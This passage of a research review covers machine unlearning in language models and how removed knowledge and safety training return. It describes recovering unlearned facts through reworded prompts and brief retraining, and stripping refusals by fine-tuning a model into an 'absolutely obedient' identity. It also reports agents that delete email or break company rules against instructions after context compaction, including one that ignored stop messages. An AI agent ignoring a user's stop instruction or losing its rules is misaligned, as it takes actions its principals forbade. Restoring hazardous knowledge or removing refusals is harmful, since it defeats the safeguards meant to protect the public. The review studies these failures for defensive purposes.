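| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | Not tested |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | Not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

The scores of the two prompt-based methods fell sharply as the forget set grew from 40 questions to 400, and Gupta and colleagues left both methods out of the recovery test. Part of the drop may be due to the larger sample, because a test with more data can detect smaller differences between models. For the same reason, a high score on only 40 questions is weak evidence that two models are alike.

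For the recovery test, a second language model rephrased the 40 questions about two authors in eight styles, including role play and sentence completion, and revised the attempts that failed. A judge model rated from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer each response revealed, and any rating above 0.2 counted as a recovery. By this measure, the best method lowered the recovery rate by less than 15 percentage points. Even the plainest style, a direct request for a full factual answer, succeeded 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of the time.

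Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a blog post about the study, describes a gap between information appearing forgotten and being hard to recover. The size of that gap is uncertain because forget quality and the recovery rate measure different things. The study compares its recovery rates with those of the model before unlearning, but the rate for a model never trained on data about the two authors would be more informative. In the paper's leading example, the model gives Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, which it could have guessed from his surname.

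Other answers are much harder to guess. One model said that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, and another reproduced a long sentence about how the jobs of a different author's parents had influenced his writing. If easy guesses explained most recoveries, models should tend to recover answers to the same questions whatever the unlearning method. But the ratings for different methods were only weakly correlated, with coefficients of at most 0.29, although errors by the judge would also weaken the correlation.

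One researcher checked ten responses without seeing the judge's ratings and agreed with the judge on seven. On the other three, the judge had counted two plausible but false answers as recoveries and missed one real recovery. The researchers chose the ten responses to cover different methods and styles, so they can't be used to estimate the judge's overall error rate.

Asking plain questions in seven other languages recovered far less, succeeding in 33 of 1,116 attempts (2.95 per cent). The rate was 10 per cent in German, 5 per cent in Spanish, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. These rates are not directly comparable with the English ones, because the attempts involved no strategic rewording and were scored by word overlap with the reference answer instead of by the judge. The results also cover only the unlearned models. The original model learned about the authors in English, so it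 might have failed many of the same questions.

### Evidence from internal activations

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines publicly released models that other researchers had tried to make forget hazardous cyber security knowledge. It concludes that most of the unlearning methods tested appear to hide this knowledge rather than remove it.

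Some of these models did little better than chance when they had to pick an answer by its letter. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. A model with no relevant knowledge should rank the correct answer first for about a quarter of these questions, or somewhat more if some wrong answers are implausible.

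The news report describes two ways in which the unlearning methods hide answers. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance that disrupts the rest of the computation. In others, including those unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO, the correct answer seems to form in the middle layers before later layers suppress it.

For two methods, the disturbance moved the model's activations in one shared direction. When the researchers removed that direction, the correct answer ranked first on more than 70 per cent of questions, up from less than half. Palit and colleagues had similarly found that removing a shared change after ordinary fine-tuning restored many old facts. These edits add no facts to the model, so the recovered answers must have come from its weights.

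The other nine models failed this test but may have retained the knowledge. The correct answer might have ranked second, or returned after a little retraining.

### Reversible and irreversible unlearning

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning by what happens when training resumes. Let E₀ be a model's accuracy before unlearning, E_u its accuracy afterwards, and E_r its accuracy after a short period of relearning. Then

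reversible: E_u ≪ E_r ≈ E₀

irreversible: E_u ≈ E_r ≪ E₀

The sign ≪ means "much lower than". In the reversible case, accuracy collapses and then returns to about its original level, while in the irreversible case it stays low. Xu and colleagues add a stricter category, the one a developer wants, in which accuracy on the forget set stays low but the model's other abilities remain close to normal.

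The six methods tested were all versions of gradient ascent, NPO or training on random labels. In one experiment, the Yi-6B language model received 100 removal requests in a row for scientific abstracts and computer code. Before unlearning, it was 78.9 per cent accurate on the forget set and 65.5 per cent accurate on the retain set. The table shows the results for gradient ascent at three learning rates.

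| Learning rate | Forget set, after unlearning | Forget set, after relearning | Retain set, after unlearning | Retain set, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The damage was reversible at the two lower rates. At the highest rate it was irreversible, but the model had also lost nearly everything else, so the run does not meet the stricter definition. Most of the irreversible cases fail it for the same reason. After a single removal request, the damage was milder, and relearning largely reversed it. For example, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set to 60.3 per cent, and relearning raised it to 76.9 per cent.

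These recoveries are weaker evidence of stored facts than they may seem. After a single request, the relearning data were the forget set itself, so the training could have taught the material again. After 100 requests, relearning took one model to 83.8 per cent on the forget set, well above its original score, so it had probably learned something new. Accuracy at predicting text also depends heavily on general knowledge of English and code, which a model would have even if it had never seen the forget set. Xu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on unrelated text can also restore the original behaviour. Unrelated text would not reteach the forget set, but the recovery could still reflect general knowledge.

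To look beyond accuracy, they compared each layer's activations before and after unlearning with four diagnostics:

- *PCA similarity* measures whether the activations still vary mainly in the same directions.
- *PCA shift* measures how far they have moved as a group.
- *Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, measures whether the layer still treats the same inputs as alike.
- *Fisher information* estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

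CKA in its usual linear form is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here X and Y hold the layer's activations for the same inputs before and after unlearning, with the average subtracted. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the layer still arranges the inputs in the same pattern after unlearning, even if the whole pattern has rotated or changed size.

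The activations kept most of their structure in the reversible cases but changed substantially in the irreversible ones. Xu and colleagues attribute the reversible cases to small weight changes near the output. Suppose the last layer gives "Marrowick" a score of 5 and the next-highest answer a score of 3. Lowering the score for "Marrowick" to 1 changes the answer, although every earlier layer still does the same computation.

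The diagnostics measure how a layer represents text in general, so a high value does not show that a particular fact has survived. Membership inference can also mislead. In the run with the highest learning rate, relearning returned the attack's score to its original level or slightly above, while the model's accuracy stayed close to zero.

### Relearning from harmless data

Training on the forget set may teach the model the facts again, so researchers also train on data that doesn't contain the facts they test. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that nobody could infer from those. Accuracy on the facts left out of retraining returned to 88 per cent of its original level, according to 凤凰网. Zheng and colleagues used the same control for ordinary forgetting.

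Fine-tuning can restore unlearned information even when the new data include none of the removed material, an effect researchers call benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters. The common explanation was that text on the same topic restores the lost information, and results on a benchmark called BLUR seemed to confirm this.

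Yoon, Hong and colleagues found two problems with BLUR. Its datasets differ in size, so a single pass through a larger one gives the model more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement can miss the peak. When the researchers gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the highest score, related text lost most of its advantage. In the Harry Potter test, even meaningless Latin filler restored about as much information as text about Harry Potter.

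They then separated topic from sentence structure in an experiment on TOFU. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters unlearned ten invented authors. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The second asked for the names of different authors in nearly the same words as the test. To measure how much two sentences s₁ and s₂ looked alike, the researchers used

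similarity = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other, and |s| is the length of a sentence in characters. The similarity to the test questions averaged 0.45 for the set about different authors and 0.23 for the set about the same authors.

The set about different authors consistently restored more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, a few training steps on this set brought names back, while many steps on the set about the same authors restored none, even though that set contained the missing names. One of its answers said that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, yet the model still could not name the author born there. A third unlearning method, SCRUB, suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO, but the similarly worded questions restored them completely.

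The overlap rule for interference helps explain the result, because similarly worded questions have similar gradients in the unlearned model. Unlearning ten names seems to have made the model less likely to answer any question of that kind, and training on data about other authors reversed this. The names must have survived in the weights, because that data did not include them.

### Re-emergence after later updates

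Benign relearning can happen when developers fine-tune a model to add information or improve its performance. These routine updates can undo an earlier removal without any attacker being involved. Yoon, Hong and colleagues report that Deeb and Roger found that fine-tuning on subjects such as chemistry could restore answers about business that a model had unlearned.

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. After they erased certain concepts, fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated images could bring those concepts back. They call this "concept resurgence". A model that passes a test immediately after unlearning may therefore fail it after the next update.

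### Methods that slow or resist recovery

If similar wording drives benign relearning, varying the wording before unlearning should reduce it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues paraphrased the questions in the forget set so that they no longer shared one structure. They report that this consistently suppressed benign relearning, made forgetting faster and reduced the damage to other abilities. Because the method targets similar wording, it may work less well against relearning that has another cause.

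In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) tested whether models with equal scores after unlearning recover information equally fast. Their method, LOCUS, finds the parts of a network that contribute most to hazardous answers and changes them in ways meant to preserve other abilities. They compared LOCUS with gradient ascent and other methods on questions about biological, chemical and cyber security, starting each recovery test at about 40 per cent accuracy.

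The researchers could recover the capability after every unlearning method, both by manipulating the models' activations and by briefly retraining the models on the hazardous subject. Models unlearned with LOCUS generally recovered more slowly. Das and Roy say that LOCUS delays recovery rather than preventing it, and note that models with similar scores immediately after unlearning can differ in how easily a capability returns.

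The models had not lost all of the knowledge before the recovery tests began. Guessing among four answers gives 25 per cent accuracy. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, and k is the share it knows, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

On this simple assumption, 40 per cent accuracy means a model still knew roughly a fifth of the answers. The original Qwen3 model, at 62.1 per cent, knew roughly half. The experiment therefore compares partly unlearned models with one another and cannot show whether any of them came close to a model that had never learned the subject.

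In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had an unwanted ability and trained it to copy the outputs of another model that had never had it. The first model came to behave nearly the same as the second, but it quickly regained the ability during further training.

The researchers then trained a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs, a method known as distillation. The new network learned the ability about as slowly as the model that had never had it. Both copies had learned from the same outputs, so the difference in speed came from their starting weights. Information that has no effect on a model's outputs cannot reach a new network through distillation.

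Developers usually don't have a model that never learned the ability, so Lee and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need one. They suppress the ability in the original model, then damage a copy of the suppressed model by adding random noise to its weights. They repair the copy by training it on the suppressed model's outputs. Adding more noise makes the repaired model more resistant to relearning but requires more repair. In small models with artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the method at its strongest setting matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. The method also made relearning harder on the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

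This is the best evidence that unlearning can do more than hide an ability. It does not show that the model meets the retrain standard, because two models can relearn at similar speeds and still differ in other ways. Distillation can also pass on any unwanted information that the suppressed model still reveals in its outputs.

### A belief never learned, lost or unlearned

A model may fail to name Dorrit Hale's birthplace because it never learned the fact, lost it in ordinary training, or unlearned it. The studies of ordinary forgetting and unlearning suggest that these three cases differ in the following ways.

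| | Never learned | Lost in ordinary training | Deliberately unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A guess or an admission of ignorance | Often an answer from the newer training data | A refusal, a wrong answer or nonsense, depending on the method |
| Internal traces | None of the fact itself | Often strong at first, weaker after long training | Present in most of the models tested |
| Relearning cost | The baseline for comparison | Often lower, but sometimes higher after long training | Often low, but near the baseline after distillation into a new network |

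Researchers have compared some of these conditions directly. Zhou compared partly forgotten facts with facts the model had never learned. Luo and colleagues compared how a network relearns suppressed grammar rules with how a new network first learns them. Lee and colleagues compared models that had unlearned an ability with one that had never had it.

None of these studies compares all three conditions using the same model, facts and relearning data, and none directly compares ordinary forgetting with unlearning. Deeb and Roger tested recovery after unlearning, and Zheng and colleagues tested it after ordinary forgetting. Because they used different models, facts and amounts of retraining, their figures cannot show which kind of loss is more complete.

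A fair comparison should also account for how unlikely the answer was when relearning began. A model that had never been trained on text about Hale might give Marrowick a probability of one in a thousand, while a model that had unlearned the fact might give it one in a million. If each training step raised the log-odds by 1, the first model would need about 7 steps to reach a probability of one half, and the second about 14. A tester who counted steps might conclude that unlearning had removed the fact especially thoroughly, when it had only lowered the answer's initial probability. The unusually low probability could also reveal that someone had tried to remove Marrowick in particular.

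## How agents lose safety rules and safety training

Unlearning is meant to remove something from a model for good. Developers want an agent's safety rules and safety training to last, but the agent can lose both in ordinary use. A rule a user types at the start of a session exists only in the context window, and compaction can remove it without changing the model. A trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is stored in the weights, where later training can weaken it.

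### The deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant she was running on a Mac mini with access to her email (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked the agent to suggest messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting email anyway and continued while she messaged it from her phone to stop, so she ran to the computer.

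Yue says her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Only the summary that the agent was working from could confirm her explanation. Gizmodo reports that the agent later said it remembered the instruction and had violated it, which counts against her explanation. But the agent wrote this after Yue had complained, so it may have learned the rule from her complaints. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new messages telling it to stop.

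In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in a controlled experiment. They gave an agent an inbox, tools for listing, reading and deleting email, and the instruction not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it into a summary. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted email afterwards in 30 of them. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction (8 per cent), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37 per cent).

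The researchers then repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, using the same summaries and mailboxes. Sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction probably caused more than half of them. The summaries may have caused some of the rest. Wang and colleagues describe one session in which the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email and spam.

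### Company rules and trained norms

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested other rules and more models. In each episode, an agent receives a rule, does routine work, and then gets a request that would break the rule. In one, the rule forbids email to anyone outside the company, and the final request is to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's last action, in this case the recipient's address.

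Chen tested seven models on nine such tasks, three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. With the rule in the full context, the models broke it in none of 189 episodes. After a single compaction, they broke it in 30 per cent of episodes. The rate was 59 per cent for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4 per cent for Gemini-3.5-flash, and zero for GLM-5.1.

A judge model checked whether the rule survived in 405 summaries, including some from runs with hostile text in the context. The agents never broke the rule when it was in the summary, but broke it 38 per cent of the time when it was missing. Three judges rechecked 81 compacted episodes and found almost the same rates, zero and 40 per cent. When Chen never stated a rule, the models did the forbidden thing 47 per cent of the time, so an agent whose summary lacks the rule behaves much like one that never received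 it.

Five of the nine tasks test arbitrary company rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write email in English. The other four test norms that models usually learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the company rules and by 6 points for the trained norms. The trained norms are also stored in the model's weights, which compaction doesn't change, whereas the company rules exist only in the context. Chen points out that safety benchmarks mostly test the trained norms, which may be why the problem went unnoticed.

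### The summary and the agent

In most agents, the same model writes the summary and then works from it. Chen separated the two jobs, using three models and only the company rules. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule, with 15 episodes for each combination of models.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
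| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed the most reliable model, but it broke the rule in more than half of the episodes in which it worked from another model's summary. Its good record came from the summaries it wrote. The average violation rate ranged from 9 to 60 per cent depending on the summarizer, and from 29 to 55 per cent depending on the agent. Chen therefore slightly overstates the result in concluding that the summarizer, not the agent, drives the failure.

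Another test checked whether agents simply lose track of rules in long sessions. GLM never broke the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when given a summary that left the rule out, but never when the rule was put back into the same summary. Length was therefore not the cause in this experiment, although many real sessions are far longer.

Shorter summaries left out the rule more often. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent. The main experiment also used a tight limit, so its 30 per cent violation rate is not an estimate of how often deployed agents break rules. Violations were more common with an existing summarizer from LangMem, a package for agent memory. DeepSeek broke the rule in 95 per cent of 20 episodes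 and GLM in 70 per cent.

### Losses over long tasks

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work for hours and compact their context into a summary many times. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it may run but not read. Three rules forbid copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. The agent writes each summary from a context that begins with the previous summary, so it can't recover a rule once a summary has left it out.

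The summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Some of the increase over time may come from mixing these models, since they compact at different rates and the later summaries may come mostly from the models that omit more rules.

The loss of the rules hardly showed in task scores. For the two models with million-token windows, more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to performance. An agent can reread its files to find out what it was building, but the rules were only in the conversation. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so losing the rules cannot explain why they began.

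Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them. It lost 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, 36 per cent of those about how to work, and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. If every later summary also kept 81 per cent of what remained, about 35 per cent of the instructions would survive five compactions.

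Wang and colleagues found that only 17 per cent of instructions survived a single compaction, but their test was harder. They mostly used smaller open models, stated each instruction once at the start of a 100,000-token transcript, and filled the rest with unrelated material. In one set of transcripts, about 90 per cent of instructions survived when the context was only 10,000 tokens long.

### Rules that lose force while still present

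An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context window. The agent has lost no information, but the rule affects its behaviour less. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests this by giving a model a constraint in the first turn of a conversation and requiring the model to follow it in every later turn. Even with a single constraint, accuracy fell steadily, by up to 12 per cent over 50 turns.

Prohibitions may weaken sooner than requirements, according to *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026). By turn 13 of a routine debugging session, Mistral Large 3 still included a required incident number in every reply, but 63 per cent of those replies broke a rule against bullet points. Two other models also began to break this rule, while Gemma 4 31B followed it throughout. These are formatting rules, and agents might follow a ban on deleting files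 more reliably. Still, a supervisor who checked only for the incident number would wrongly conclude that the agent was following all its instructions.

Asking the agent to repeat the rule is not a reliable check either. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) notes that a model can recall a constraint without complying with it. If Yue's agent did remember her instruction, this may be what went wrong.

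### Keeping rules in force

The simplest remedy when compaction removes a rule is to put it back. In Chen's version, the software stores the rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction, using about 47 tokens each time. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models without making the agents overcautious. They completed 99 per cent of permitted actions with the rule re-inserted, compared with 90 per cent when the rule stayed in an uncompacted context.

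The remedy works only for a rule that someone can quote, and the software has to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small language model for this. It reads each message from the user and copies any lasting instruction to a list, which the software adds to every summary. The list captured 90 to 95 per cent of the instructions. When models had to choose between two actions, one of which followed the instruction, the list raised the share of correct choices from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent. If the list is in external memory, it also needs to be exempt from any decay rule.

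Operators can also put rules in the system message, which holds their standing instructions and which some agent software doesn't compact. Rules that Chen placed there survived, but the same rules often disappeared when they came from a user's message, a memory entry or a document. This option doesn't protect instructions that a user types into a chat, as Yue did.

Re-inserting a rule helps less when an agent breaks the rule despite having it in context. A developer can instead enforce the rule outside the model. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm that must avoid an obstacle. Separate software stores the obstacle's position and checks the planned route before the arm moves, so safety does not depend on what the model has in its context. An email program could similarly block every deletion until the user presses a button. This works only for rules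 that a program can check, and a program can detect a deletion much more easily than a tactless message.

### Refusals lost and regained

Further training can remove what a model learned in earlier training, which compaction can't do. Zheng and colleagues started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused all the harmful requests in a standard test. They fine-tuned it for ten passes on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an absolutely obedient agent, and its refusal rate fell to zero. They then used the original model to write refusals to ten harmful requests and trained the altered model on those for another ten passes, which raised its refusal rate to about 99 per cent.

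Zheng and colleagues consider it implausible that ten examples could erase what a model had learned from more than 100,000. They conclude that the model kept its safety training but stopped applying it, and they explain forgotten facts the same way.

The argument is weaker for refusals than for facts, because ten refusals might well teach a model to refuse in general. Refusing is a simple response that is correct for every request in the test, and the score doesn't measure whether the model also started refusing harmless requests. Giving the same ten refusals to a model that never had safety training would show how much of the recovery was new learning.

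### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that safety training is fragile because it uses far less data than pretraining, a model's initial training on general text. In their account, further training disturbs the effects of safety training much more than those of pretraining, so the model moves back toward its pretrained behaviour. They call this tendency elasticity.

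Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. A model of limited size that has to compress several datasets together does best by giving priority to the largest. If a developer adds a small new dataset, the fit to each old dataset gets worse roughly in inverse proportion to its size:

|D_pre| · Δ_pre ≈ |D_safe| · Δ_safe

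Here |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is how much the model's fit to it worsens. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

The derivation assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another, so these numbers should not be taken literally. Ji and colleagues tested the idea more directly by saving copies of several models at three stages of fine-tuning, then training earlier copies on answers from later ones and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Moving a model back toward an earlier stage produced a lower training loss than moving it forward in all 27 comparisons, although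 some differences were tiny.

They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started out safer, but a small amount of unsafe training made them deteriorate faster and left them performing worse. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and models with more pretraining.

### Traces of earlier safety training

Safety training can still affect a model after its behaviour has returned to what it was before. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until the share of safe answers was within about half a percentage point of its original level, and then on safe answers again. The longer the first round of safety training had lasted, the faster the models became safe in the second, although they all started that round with nearly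 the same share of safe answers.

The first round also left a trace in the model's probabilities. Just before the second round, Huang and colleagues measured the average log-probability that Gemma 2 2B gave to each token of the original safe answers. In one run it was −1.376 before any of this training, −1.152 after 128 steps of safety training and its reversal, and −1.041 after 1,024 steps and the reversal. From the first figure to the last, the probability per token rose by about 40 per cent, even though the model's safety score was back where it started.

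Elasticity alone does not explain why the trace grew with the length of the earlier training. The trace is another example of relearning savings, but for safe behaviour rather than a fact. Some of the savings may come from familiarity with the wording of the safe answers, because both rounds of training used the same kind of text.

Harmful training also has effects that remain after corrective training. Huang and colleagues trained models to give harmful advice, corrected them with good advice, and then resumed the harmful training. The models returned to bad behaviour faster if the original harmful training had been longer.

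Their theory also suggests why some safety training is easier to undo. Training raises the probability of the answers in the new data and lowers the probability of the answers the model gives now, especially those it gives most often. In the simplest case, each answer is a single token and learning one answer has no direct effect on the others. The part of the change that depends on the model's present answers is then proportional to

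rebound = −s · N_safe + (1 − s) · N_unsafe

where s is the share of safe answers. N_safe measures how concentrated the safe answers are, and it equals the sum of their squared probabilities when only safe answers count. It is 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten refusals. N_unsafe is the same measure for unsafe answers. With s = 0.9 and N_unsafe = 0.1, the rebound is −0.89 for a model with one refusal and −0.08 for a model with ten.

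The experiments are consistent with this prediction, although they don't measure the rebound directly. Huang and colleagues safety-trained models on one fixed refusal, ten standard refusals, ordinary varied answers, or answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on less varied answers lost their safety faster in later training, even when that training used only general instructions unrelated to safety.

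### What a safety test can establish

A safety test result applies to the particular weights and context tested. Yue's agent had in effect passed a test for weeks on a small inbox, and every model in Chen's study followed every rule until compaction. A test session should therefore be long enough to trigger compaction several times, and it should include rules specific to the agent's job as well as the norms models learn in training. Developers also need to repeat safety tests after each round of fine-tuning, even if the new data are unrelated to safety.

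A model may have changed even if its score returns to its old level. Huang and colleagues warn against judging alignment by behaviour alone, because a model that seems to have recovered may need very little training to misbehave again. A developer who has corrected a fault could check for this by giving the same harmful training to a copy of the corrected model and to a model that never had the fault, then comparing how quickly each begins to misbehave.

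### Further training with less damage to safety

Developers often need to train a deployed model on new tasks. They can replay safety examples as they do so, but they need a suitable set each time. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, instead leave out the new examples most likely to damage the model's safety training. They measure the length of each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly the example would change the model, and train on the 20% of examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. The examples with the longest gradients often required very short answers, whereas the safety-trained models tended to write long ones.

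They fine-tuned three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. None of this material was harmful. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the four stages. EWC limits changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and O-LoRA keeps the weight changes for different tasks in separate directions.

| Training method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
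|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Selection by gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Selecting examples at random also helped somewhat, probably because training on fewer examples changes a model less, but selecting them by gradient helped much more. The rates varied widely between stages, so small differences between methods mean little. Average performance on the new tasks was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning for Llama and slightly higher for the other two models.

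Selection by gradient reduced the damage but did not prevent it, and it requires 51 per cent more computation. Before any fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 2.1 per cent of the time with Qwen 2.5 and 3.2 per cent with Llama. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety better, with harmful requests succeeding 8.4, 13.3 and 3.0 per cent of the time, but it lowered scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

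## Removing dangerous, private or planted information

Developers want safety training to last, but a model or agent can also store information that should be removed, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, a stranger's medical history, or a false account number that an attacker planted in its notes. How complete the removal must be depends on who might try to recover the information and what they could do with it.

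### The safety argument for unlearning

Developers who unlearn hazardous knowledge hope to show that their model would give little help to someone planning, for instance, a biological attack. The argument needs three premises:

1. The model does not show the knowledge, however people question it.
2. It still lacks the knowledge after cheap attempts at recovery.
3. Nobody can rebuild the knowledge from what the model still knows, or supply it from outside.

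Benchmark scores are mainly relevant to the first premise, and are hard to interpret even there. Das and Roy reduced the Qwen3 model's accuracy on the WMDP questions to 38.9 per cent, still above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while the model kept 95.8 per cent of its general performance. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right, so a model can beat chance without knowing any biology. For a fairer test, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. In a separate test, they compared the probability of each answer without showing the model the alternatives.

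Most unlearning methods leave the removed information recoverable with little further training. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo the safeguards developers add after pretraining.

The third premise can also fail when the other two hold. The model may deduce a missing fact from related ones, or a user may paste a scientific paper into its context window. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the paper could read it without a model, so the model might add little. That argument is weaker if the person needs help understanding or applying the paper.

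### Private and public weights

The premises are easier to defend when people can use a model only through a company's interface than when anyone can download its weights.

| Premise | Behind a company's interface | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not show the knowledge | Separate classifiers can block questions and answers | Users can run the model without the classifiers |
| Cheap recovery fails | Outsiders can try prompts, and can retrain the model only if the company offers this | Anyone can edit or retrain the model |
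| Nobody can supply the knowledge | The company controls the search tools and can screen what users paste in | Users can connect any tool or document |

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that people have found easy ways around classifiers. A company that discovers such a trick can change its classifiers the same day, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has already released. It also has to retest the model after updating it, because updates can bring back unlearned knowledge.

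### Never teaching the material

A developer can instead keep hazardous text out of the pretraining data, so that there is nothing to unlearn. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. Their strict filter discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged and kept them. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training computation, and the models' unrelated abilities did not measurably decline.

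O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards, but it did not improve the filtered models' answers about biological threats.

This resistance is comparatively large but still small in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. One of the retraining runs took about ten hours on a single chip, which would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the data to be the harder part. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more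 than $200,000 to make, even though they cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Filtering therefore protects better against attackers who lack the right text than against those who have it.

Maiwald and colleagues tested this with protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from text. They withheld viral proteins from the training data and later fine-tuned the models on them. Even the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, recovered its lost performance for $47 to $79 of computing time. The filter had also worked unevenly. It lowered the correlation between predicted and laboratory-measured effects of mutations by 0.34 for proteins from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.02 for those from the influenza family.

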